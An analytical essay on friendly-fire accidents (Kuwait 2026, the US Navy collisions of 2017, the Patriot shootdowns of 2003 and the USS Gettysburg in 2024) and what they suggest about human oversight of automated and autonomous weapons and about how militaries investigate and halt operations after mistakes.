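Although the mistake Ramos describes was a human one, he concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in ground combat. He does not object to machines that inform the decision, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter to confuse a sensor.

In a war zone, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and someone at an upstairs window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Ramos argues that soldiers tell the difference by inferring intentions from behaviour and context, whereas a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned and produces probabilities, which he does not consider judgement. He thinks more data will not solve some problems, although Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive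 of Google, and others expect more data and computing power to close the gap.

Much depends on whether he is right about that, and finding out requires testing, because a description of how computers process images can't settle it. We would have to test soldiers, too, to learn how well they tell a rifle from a broom, since a description of their neurons wouldn't show it.

Khowst is also an awkward example for Heller, because the context itself misled the Rangers. They knew the enemy was near and had been fighting for most of a day, so they took the people they saw for enemies. With elite troops, air support and good communications, Ramos was about as close as a real officer gets to the ideal soldier whom Heller accuses critics of imagining.

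The story better supports an argument about what happens after a mistake. Ramos understood from one radio call what had gone wrong, and nobody had to ask who was responsible. Heller separates objections to the consequences of autonomous weapons from objections of principle, such as the view that whoever decides to kill must be capable of suffering for it. Ramos remembers his stomach dropping when he heard the call. Better software would not answer an objection of principle, but such an objection will not persuade someone who only wants fewer people shot by mistake.

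### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Ramos gives the sky as his example of an easy environment. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US and Israeli war against Iran and seven months before he published his essay. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

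A day later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible, not the ground-based missile battery that many people had inferred from "air defences". A US official told the newspaper that one pilot had fired three missiles. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles!* (2026), which quotes that report, puts all three losses within 15 minutes. The physical evidence also fits a fighter, because the damage was concentrated around the tails, whereas a large surface-to-air missile would probably have torn the jets apart and killed the crews. A video analysed in Newdick's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) appears to show the F/A-18 and a burning F-15E in the same frame, close enough for the pilot to have seen what the target was.

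Three safeguards should have prevented this. According to a former US Air Force pilot quoted by EurAsian Times, a pilot on air defence first sends a coded IFF query. If no friendly answer comes back, the pilot flies close enough to look. Even an aircraft the pilot can't identify is not a target until it shows hostile intent. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es were answering IFF queries, but if they weren't, that would explain only why the first safeguard failed.

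The American crews had little chance to correct the mistake themselves. A heat-seeking missile gives off no radar signal, so the crews may not have known they were under attack until the warhead exploded. They might have noticed the Kuwaiti fighter's radar, but they probably knew that friendly fighters were patrolling and had no reason to see the signal as a threat.

### What the inquiry has found

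By early December 2026, nine months later, neither government had published a cause. Kuwait accepted responsibility and both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which its analysts updated in October, lists three F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire and gives no further explanation. (The same list has only one F-15E destroyed over Iran.)

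By May, the Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot the jets down. This is probably true, but the evidence is still anonymous officials' accounts and some videos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* referred more cautiously to "at least one" F/A-18, which leaves open whether a second pilot took part.

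Why the Kuwaiti pilot fired is much less certain. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that someone could conceivably launch one missile by accident, but not three. The former pilot's best explanation was that a ground controller had wrongly directed the Kuwaiti pilot onto the F-15Es, and that the Kuwaiti pilot then saw what he wanted to see, but even that seemed "bordering on implausible". Another possibility is that the Kuwaiti pilot mistook the F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s. One analyst asked whether he had attacked an ally on purpose, which Newdick finds hard to believe.

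### Does human error stay single?

Scharre contrasts soldiers, who make different mistakes from one another, with copies of a machine, which all make the same one. But a person can also repeat a mistake, and if the *Journal*'s account is right, one person did so three times in a quarter of an hour.

A pilot who has concluded that a formation is Iranian will go on believing it until contrary evidence arrives, and a successful shot doesn't provide any. A weapon that has mistaken one bus for a troop carrier is in the same position when it encounters another. None of the early accounts describes anyone calling the pilot off. CENTCOM mentioned only three F-15Es, so the attack may have ended because the pilot had no targets left.

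But the mistake apparently stayed with that one pilot. Other Kuwaiti pilots were presumably flying that week with the same training and under the same threat, and there are no reports that they shot down Americans. If the fault had been in software that every Kuwaiti fighter carried, any American aircraft over the country could have been shot down too. The part of Scharre's claim that still holds is that a person's error can repeat but doesn't automatically spread to other pilots.

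Even this weaker claim depends on the cause of the error, because people who share a source of information can fail together, much as machines do. If a ground controller had labelled the F-15Es as hostile, any pilot under that controller would have received the same wrong information, and several might have acted on it.

A second person doesn't always catch a mistake. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s met two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, got no proper IFF response and flew past to identify them by sight. The lead pilot took them for Iraqi gunships and asked the other pilot to confirm. The second pilot answered "Tally two", meaning only that two helicopters were in sight, but the lead pilot took it as agreement. Each pilot then shot down one helicopter without anyone having checked the lead pilot's identification, and 26 people died.

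### Two collisions in 2017

The US Navy's collisions of 2017 are among the best-documented cases of a military service tracing crews' mistakes to a shared cause, although they involved no weapons. They also show that finding such a cause can take a long time.

Around 1:30 a.m. on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was off the coast of Japan when the container ship *ACX Crystal* approached from its right. The rules of navigation required the destroyer to give way. The officer in charge of the bridge neither turned nor slowed in time and did not call the captain. The sailors in the ship's combat centre, who had their own radar, did not warn the bridge. The collision tore open the destroyer's side, and seven sailors drowned in their sleeping quarters.

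The *Fitzgerald* accident was the third of the year for the Navy's ships in the western Pacific. The cruiser *Antietam* had run aground in January, and the cruiser *Lake Champlain* had hit a fishing boat in May. The Navy investigated and announced in mid-August that it was removing the *Fitzgerald*'s captain and two other leaders, but the other ships kept to their schedules.

Days later, on 21 August, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was approaching the busy Singapore Strait before dawn. A sailor was controlling both rudder and engines from a touch screen and having trouble holding course. The captain ordered a second sailor, at the next console, to take over the engines. While transferring the engines, the crew also moved the steering to the second console without realizing it. The first sailor found that the wheel no longer did anything and reported a loss of steering.

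The rudder was working, but a different console was controlling it. The ship drifted left. The captain gave the order to slow down, but the controls for the two propellers were not linked, and the second sailor slowed only the left one, which pulled the ship further left. About three minutes after the report, the destroyer crossed in front of the tanker *Alnic MC*, and the tanker's bow hit its side, killing ten sailors.

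The crew could have overridden the system at any time in those three minutes by steering from the second console, but they didn't know which station had control. Some of the sailors on the bridge were on loan from the *Antietam*, which had different controls, and had received little training on this ship's.

### From a pause to a refit

On the day of the *McCain* collision, Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, ordered an operational pause across all its fleets and a wider inquiry, the Comprehensive Review, under Admiral Philip Davidson.

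During the pause, commanders had to set aside a day or so within about a week for crews to review basic seamanship and teamwork. They staggered the days so that the Navy as a whole kept operating. That was too little time to repair a training system, and the pause was useful mainly because it got every captain to consider that the next accident could happen on their own ship.

Many US Navy ships based in Japan had been sailing on waivers after their crews' certifications expired. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 37 per cent of warfare certifications for the cruiser and destroyer crews there had expired by June 2017, more than five times the share two years earlier. The Navy cancelled the waivers and sent inspectors aboard to judge whether each crew was ready for sea.

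Davidson's team published its review on 2 November, ten weeks after the collision, with 58 recommendations. The team examined all four of the year's accidents together and found the same weaknesses behind them, including poor training, tired crews and commanders who kept accepting missions their ships weren't ready for. The Navy set up a separate group in Japan to certify ships, told captains to plan watches around sleep, gave junior officers more training in ship handling, and had warships broadcast their positions in heavy traffic.

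The National Transportation Safety Board, the civilian agency that investigates US transport accidents, took until August 2019 to publish its report on the *McCain*. The board found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely. The crew had been steering in a backup mode that let someone at one console take control without approval from the person at the other.

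That month Rear Admiral William Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said the Navy would replace touch-screen throttles with physical ones on destroyers with the same kind of bridge. In a survey, crews had overwhelmingly told the Navy they wanted this. With a pair of levers, a sailor can see and feel whether both are moving. The Navy planned to begin the work in 2020.

So a mistake that at first looked like one crew's confusion came partly from a design that other ships shared. Correcting the crews' training began within weeks. Deciding what to do about the throttles took two years, and carrying out the decision took longer. The other destroyers sailed with the touch screens in the meantime. This delay is tolerable for a ship because a trained crew, once warned, can work around a bad control, whereas an autonomous weapon can't work around its own software.

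### How an inquiry gets to the cause

After a serious accident, the US military commonly runs two investigations. Safety investigators look for the cause, and they can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. Legal investigators establish who was responsible, and their findings may end careers. The military separates the two because people who fear punishment stop talking.

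In March 2001, a Navy pilot on a training exercise in Kuwait dropped bombs on an observation post and killed six people. The US military's news service, DVIDS, reported in *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range* that the pilot had to radio that he could see both the target and the friendly troops, and then wait for clearance to drop. According to the investigators, he apparently never made the call and released the bombs before he had clearance. Only he could have told them what he thought he was looking at, and he declined an interview on his lawyer's advice.

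That inquiry reported to the head of CENTCOM on 7 April, less than four weeks after the accident. It named pilot error as the main cause and added three contributing factors. An inquiry that stops at the pilot's error can lead to that pilot's removal, but the contributing factors may still affect the next pilot. Investigators of the *McCain* accident would have found far fewer causes if they had stopped at the sailor who slowed the wrong propeller.

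### What a stand-down needs

A stand-down needs someone with the authority to order it. Richardson could give orders to every ship in the Navy. CENTCOM could have grounded American jets after the F-15E losses, but only Kuwait could have grounded its own. Jennings (2026), in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject*, notes that neither side would say which Kuwaiti unit had fired.

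That person also has to know which units to halt. The Navy had records of which crews' certifications had expired and which destroyers had touch screens. In Kuwait, the units to halt might have been one pilot, one squadron or every aircraft under a particular control centre, depending on the cause, which nobody knew that morning. Identifying the right units should be easier with autonomous weapons if the force records which software version each one runs.

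A force that halts operations also needs a condition for resuming them. The fleet-wide pause had only a time limit, so it would have ended on schedule whether or not anything had improved. The inspections in Japan set a standard that a crew had to meet. Setting the right standard requires an inquiry that finds the cause. If the Navy had decided in August 2017 that poor lookouts were its only problem, every ship could have passed a lookout test and gone back to sea with the same consoles.

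### Stopping in the middle of a war

In August 2017 nobody was attacking the US Navy in the western Pacific, so losing a day did it little harm. Kuwait was under attack when its forces shot down the F-15Es. An Iranian drone had killed six Americans there the day before, and that same week a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers heading for the large airbase at Al Udeid, as Newdick reports. Grounding fighters would have weakened the defense against such attacks.

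Suppose a country's fighters stop two attackers a day, each of which would have killed five people, and that each further mistaken shootdown would kill two. Grounding the fighters would lead to ten more deaths a day from attacks, so it would save lives overall only if it prevented more than five mistaken shootdowns a day. A commander who believes that one pilot made a mistake will keep the fighters flying, and will usually be right. If every aircraft has the same fault, five mistakes a day is no longer far-fetched, but the commander has to decide before knowing whether the pilot or the aircraft was at fault.

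War also slows the inquiry. One of the F-15E pilots from Kuwait was back on combat missions within about a month and was shot down by Iranian forces on 3 April, according to the Washington Examiner. Investigators from two countries have to share evidence, and publishing how a pilot failed to recognize a friendly aircraft could help an enemy pose as one. ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) reported the results of a US Army inquiry into the 1 March drone strike only in December, even though that strike involved no ally's mistake. The investigators recommended no discipline.

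Armed forces can sometimes reach a preliminary finding within days. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and two days later CENTCOM announced a preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted it by mistake (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The pilot survived. Because both aircraft were American, CENTCOM did not need another government's agreement to announce the finding, but it has not explained why the mistake happened. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", which is unlikely to help catch or correct such errors.

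Instead of ordering a full halt, commanders can take one crew off duty while the rest keep working, or tighten the rules for firing. Western air-defence forces have standard orders for this. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order. A commander can change the order by radio in moments while leaving the fighters in the air.

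A "weapons tight" order, which allows pilots to fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, would prevent a repeat of the mistake if the pilot had fired at an unidentified aircraft, but not if the pilot had looked at three F-15Es and felt sure they were Iranian.

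## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen. Both times, the crew felt sure that an Iraqi missile was coming at them. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

### From radar echo to launch

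A Patriot battery has a radar, a group of launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit side by side at screens. It reports to a battalion command centre, which coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force has authority over them all. The computer classifies each track by its flight profile and any identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. The soldiers see the result as a symbol, such as one for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars as the American HARM does.

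In *Blue On Blue*, Robert Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, describes how the soldiers can check the symbol. An operator selects it with a joystick and can open a page of data showing whether the object is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

What a crew may do depends largely on the symbol the system assigns to a target. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot units in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but had no assigned role against aircraft. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly when the system labelled it as one of these missiles.

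*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the Patriot's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, but a person must authorize each launch (human in the loop). In automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever meets the set criteria unless a person stops it (human on the loop). In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

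*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an attack. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for step-by-step human control, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Kahn and colleagues report that official guidance made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

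### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem airbase in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

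The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were meant to cover the many types available worldwide. A descending Tornado met them, so the computer applied its criteria correctly when it classified the aircraft as a missile. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons that Iraq was known to have.

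Both kinds of IFF failed. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado did not answer them. Ground staff had tested the aircraft's transponder before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

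The transponder was not working, and the computer treated the missing reply as one sign that the track was a hostile missile. When the soldiers queried the track, they got no reply for the same reason, which seemed to confirm the wrong label.

Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace than the crew did. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with the wider picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

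The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of under ten seconds. The British inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides, so its figure is probably more accurate. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to fire early, and waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

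The American account was much narrower than the British one. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the transponder, the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the crew's training, and flight routes planned without considering where the Patriots were. Acting on the American summary alone could have led to transponder repairs but no changes to the Patriots.

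### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radar missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Fox News report on Central Command's briefing.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gives the other side of the encounter. The radar had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile, and the crew had taken cover with the system in automatic mode, leaving it unsupervised. Neither account mentions the F-16's IFF or how long the lock lasted.

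People on the ground did not immediately understand what had happened either. The AI Incident Database quotes Riggs, who was there, recalling a white flash that everyone took for Iraqi mortar fire.

The Air Force said the pilot had not known the radar was American. Other pilots were less apologetic, and one said the Army now had "one radar they can't target us with any more", according to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, as quoted in Trench Art's account of the incident.

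Some pilots used a less violent remedy when a Patriot locked on to them. They manoeuvred sharply and radioed an airborne control aircraft, which could tell the battery to break its lock. This is the same sort of correction as the radio call that stopped the shooting in Khowst, and it requires somebody in the van to take the order.

### The Hornet, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the computer could remain in automatic mode but could not fire until someone set a launcher back to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before launch.

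Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Hornets back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. They were near Karbala, where intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports made them all "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

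An officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the instruction was in effect an order to fire. Riggs reports that two missiles launched before the crew had checked the speed data. White saw them coming and tried to dodge, but they destroyed his aircraft and killed him.

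The standby order had added a human step, which made a new mistake possible. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Sailors on the *John S. McCain* similarly did not know which console controlled the steering.

It is less clear what the soldiers saw on their screens. Central Command said they had mistaken the Hornet for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. By 2017 he was saying instead that radar interference had created a false track with no object behind it. On this account, the interceptor flew towards the imaginary missile, switched on its seeker and found the Hornet. If so, neither the soldiers nor the classification software had selected White's aircraft, and better software for telling aircraft from missiles would not have saved him. None of these accounts mentions whether the Hornet's IFF was working, but that would hardly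 matter if the track was false, because there was nothing there to answer a query.

The research organization CNA gives a third version. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes CNA's finding that the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That finding is hard to reconcile with the account in which the officer did not intend to fire. The disagreement may never be resolved because, as Riggs found, none of the battalion's data recorders had been working.

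Riggs's Army sources, whom he does not name, said the second Hornet also turned into a missile symbol on the screen of a battery about 100 miles to the south. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time, so they examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot White down. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The sources believed the fifteen missiles were friendly aircraft.

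### Two out of eleven

Hawley counted eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were fratricides. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, based on the same nine missile engagements. Eight were clear successes, the ninth was a probable one, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

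The 18 per cent is the share of Patriot engagements that shot down friendly aircraft, not the share of detected friendly aircraft that were shot down. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. These shootdowns still made up a large share of all engagements because there were so few real targets. The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1.

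If f is the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft on any one sortie, the expected number of fratricides is 41,000f, and their share of all engagements is 41,000f / (41,000f + 9). To get that share below 1 per cent, f would have to be below about 1 in 450,000, less than a twentieth of Patriot's actual rate. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two fratricides would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements. The share therefore depends on how many missiles Iraq fired as well as on how Patriot performed. It is also uncertain because it is based on only two fratricides. Even if the engagements were independent, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

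The Board found three main shortfalls. The first was the encrypted IFF system, which performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Board remained "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second was poor information sharing, which could leave a battery "very much alone" on the battlefield. The third was that Patriot operated in a way designed for heavy missile attacks. Its procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

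### An automatic system with people in it

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the study. The accidents did not surprise him. In 1992 he had written a paper warning the Army about its use of automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

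Hawley's explanation begins with the designers, who automated many of the operators' tasks and left the crew to handle whatever the computer could not, without establishing what that was or whether people could do it. The crew's job changed from operating a weapon to supervising one. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) argues that after such a change operators tend to lose their grasp of the situation and, over time, their skills. Laboratory experiments on vigilance have found similar problems.

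The Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system they were supervising. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not fully correct the problem or cover it in crew training. Patriot units prized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's inquiry criticized the training for its rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in the most important positions.

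Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Crew approval prevents attacks on friendly aircraft only when the crew rejects the computer's wrong recommendations. A crew in semi-automatic mode that has learned never to question the computer will approve almost all of them, so a wrong attack is about as likely as in automatic mode with nobody watching. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

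Hawley had a reason to see his prediction come true, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion about trust. The crews who held their fire are harder to explain. The officers who spared the second Hornet had presumably had much the same training as everyone else, but they had more time. The crew of the battery that had killed White stopped trusting their screen within about a day, without retraining. So a crew's willingness to doubt the system depends in good part, at least for a while, on having time and on knowing that the system has just been wrong.

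Operators can also make mistakes by distrusting the computer. If one of the fifteen missiles on that battery's screen had been real, the crew would have let it through out of the same caution. Hawley accepts that people who interfere too much could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. He wants operators with enough expertise to know when to doubt the computer, and that expertise takes years to acquire.

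The Army's inquiry also recommended reprimanding the officer who had given the launcher order, for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. The crew had only seconds to abort before White was killed, and their screens still showed a ballistic missile. Central Command eventually decided against any discipline.

### Ten days between shootdowns

Many people knew about the false tracks before White took off. Riggs saw them in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs they had nearly fired on a Navy F/A-18. An officer in the battalion was writing daily reports on the problem for higher command. A battery in Jordan had seen false missiles too. Douglas's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, acknowledges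 that Patriot sites in different countries did not share what they had learned about these anomalies.

Pilots knew even less. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said his son's squadron had no warning except the news that a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado.

That news also reached other Patriot crews with a misleading explanation. Riggs's battery first heard that the two dead airmen were at fault, and anyone who believed this had no reason to doubt a Patriot screen. Even a correct explanation might not have been enough, because the two shootdowns had different technical causes. The Tornado matched an overly broad profile for anti-radiation missiles, while the soldiers near Karbala saw a ballistic missile on their screen, perhaps one created by interference. Narrowing the profile on 24 March would therefore not have protected White. In both accidents, the crew had little outside information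 and was in the habit of believing the display.

Commanders could have halted every Patriot, but Iraq was still firing. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a spokesperson who said on 24 March that Patriots had destroyed six ballistic missiles. The association put the total at eight by 27 March, and it ended at nine. A halt beginning on 24 March would have let about three missiles through. If each had a one-in-ten chance of hitting a crowded camp and killing 50 people, to use invented numbers, the halt would have led to 15 deaths on average and saved White's life. Commanders also had to consider chemical warheads, so it is easy to see why nobody ordered a halt. They also opposed pausing flights. After the Tornado's loss, a US Air Force general said of air operations, "We cannot afford a pause" (PBS, 2003).

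Headquarters could have taken the simpler steps of warning every crew and pilot about the false tracks and telling crews to open the speed page before making a launcher ready. That check takes seconds, and a similar look at the flight data apparently saved the second Hornet. The crew near Karbala may not have had time for it, because their screen showed a missile about to land on their battery. With the warning, though, they would at least have known that such symbols could be false, and the officer at the command centre might have asked about the mode.

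After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. An Air Force controller now had to approve each shot, which would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile. This effective stand-down came about ten days after the first mistaken attack. It did no harm, but only because no more ballistic missiles came that the Patriots needed to stop. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, suggested a less drastic change, telling the Los Angeles Times that crews who could not tell a missile from an aeroplane needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

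### The Navy's way with Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, its shipboard equivalent. The machines can do similar things:

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a track | By hand, or in one automatic mode | By hand, or under automatic rules that sailors can switch on separately |
| Recommend an attack | Computer ranks threats and a person fires | Computer alerts sailors to threats and a person fires |
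| Attack | Computer fires unless a person stops it | Computer fires unless a person stops it |

The Army and Navy used these options differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and had two soldiers operate the system from a van. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors work to identify a track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not answer.

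A sceptical organization can run out of time as easily as a trusting one. If time was short and no correct reply came, the manual also required the crew to assume the contact was an enemy. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed practically the same reasoning.

People can also override a machine when it is correct. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner after reporting that it was a military aircraft and descending, although Aegis had correctly shown it climbing. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack. Nearly 300 people died, about a hundred times as many as in the two Patriot shootdowns.

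The accident record makes it hard to say that the Navy's approach is safer. There have been too few accidents to compare rates, and they are spread over several decades, different wars and different threats. Another Aegis ship also shot down a friendly aircraft in 2024. The Navy's practice does protect better against a wrong label if the extra people have time and look at different evidence, but it doesn't protect against a crew that misreads a correct display.

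### Which changes lasted

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added others. Aircrews were to check their IFF with a controller after every take-off, and engineers were to modify the Tornado so that the cockpit would show every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The US Army replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that it leaves the launchers ready but requires an operator to consent explicitly to each attack. If Weapon Safe had been on near Karbala, the order to ready the launchers would not have fired anything. The operator would still have had to decide whether the missile on the screen was real.

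The Army also tried moving firing decisions from the two soldiers in the van to a larger coordination centre at the battalion, modelled loosely on the combat centre of an Aegis ship. It tested the idea in 2006 with new software meant to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley's team observed the test, in which fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not met their training objectives beforehand.

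Training changed least. The laboratory built a demonstration course in which experts coached crews through difficult cases. The course went well, and units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did not reorganize its teaching around the method. The Pentagon's test director later found that Patriot had become so complex that operating it took more expertise than the Army's training standard required.

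Brookings reports that by 2020 the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews could still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did. This rule would not have protected either aircraft shot down in 2003, because the crews mistook one for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile.

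In 2017, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that the system could be wrong. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot's shots. Trainees practised cases like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's labels, but courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews still had incidents like those in Iraq, particularly when events departed from the script.

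## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles over the Red Sea at American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. Nobody died, but the first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed another jet. The ship's crew also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

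The ship's captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire, so there was a human in the loop. Aegis tracked the jets, displayed its data on them and guided the missiles. The case is still relevant to autonomous weapons because software faults, also present on other ships, helped give him a false picture of what was in the air.

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation. On 4 December 2025, almost a year after the shootdown, the Navy released the 152-page report with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the fullest timeline based on the report.

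### A stranger to its own strike group

The *Gettysburg* was the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernization, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, and it carried the latest version of Aegis. It also ran air defence for the carrier and its escorts.

The Gettysburg had hardly worked with the rest of the Truman strike group, having sailed with it on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the group before deployment but cut it to two days because supply tankers were short, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," one strike group official told investigators.

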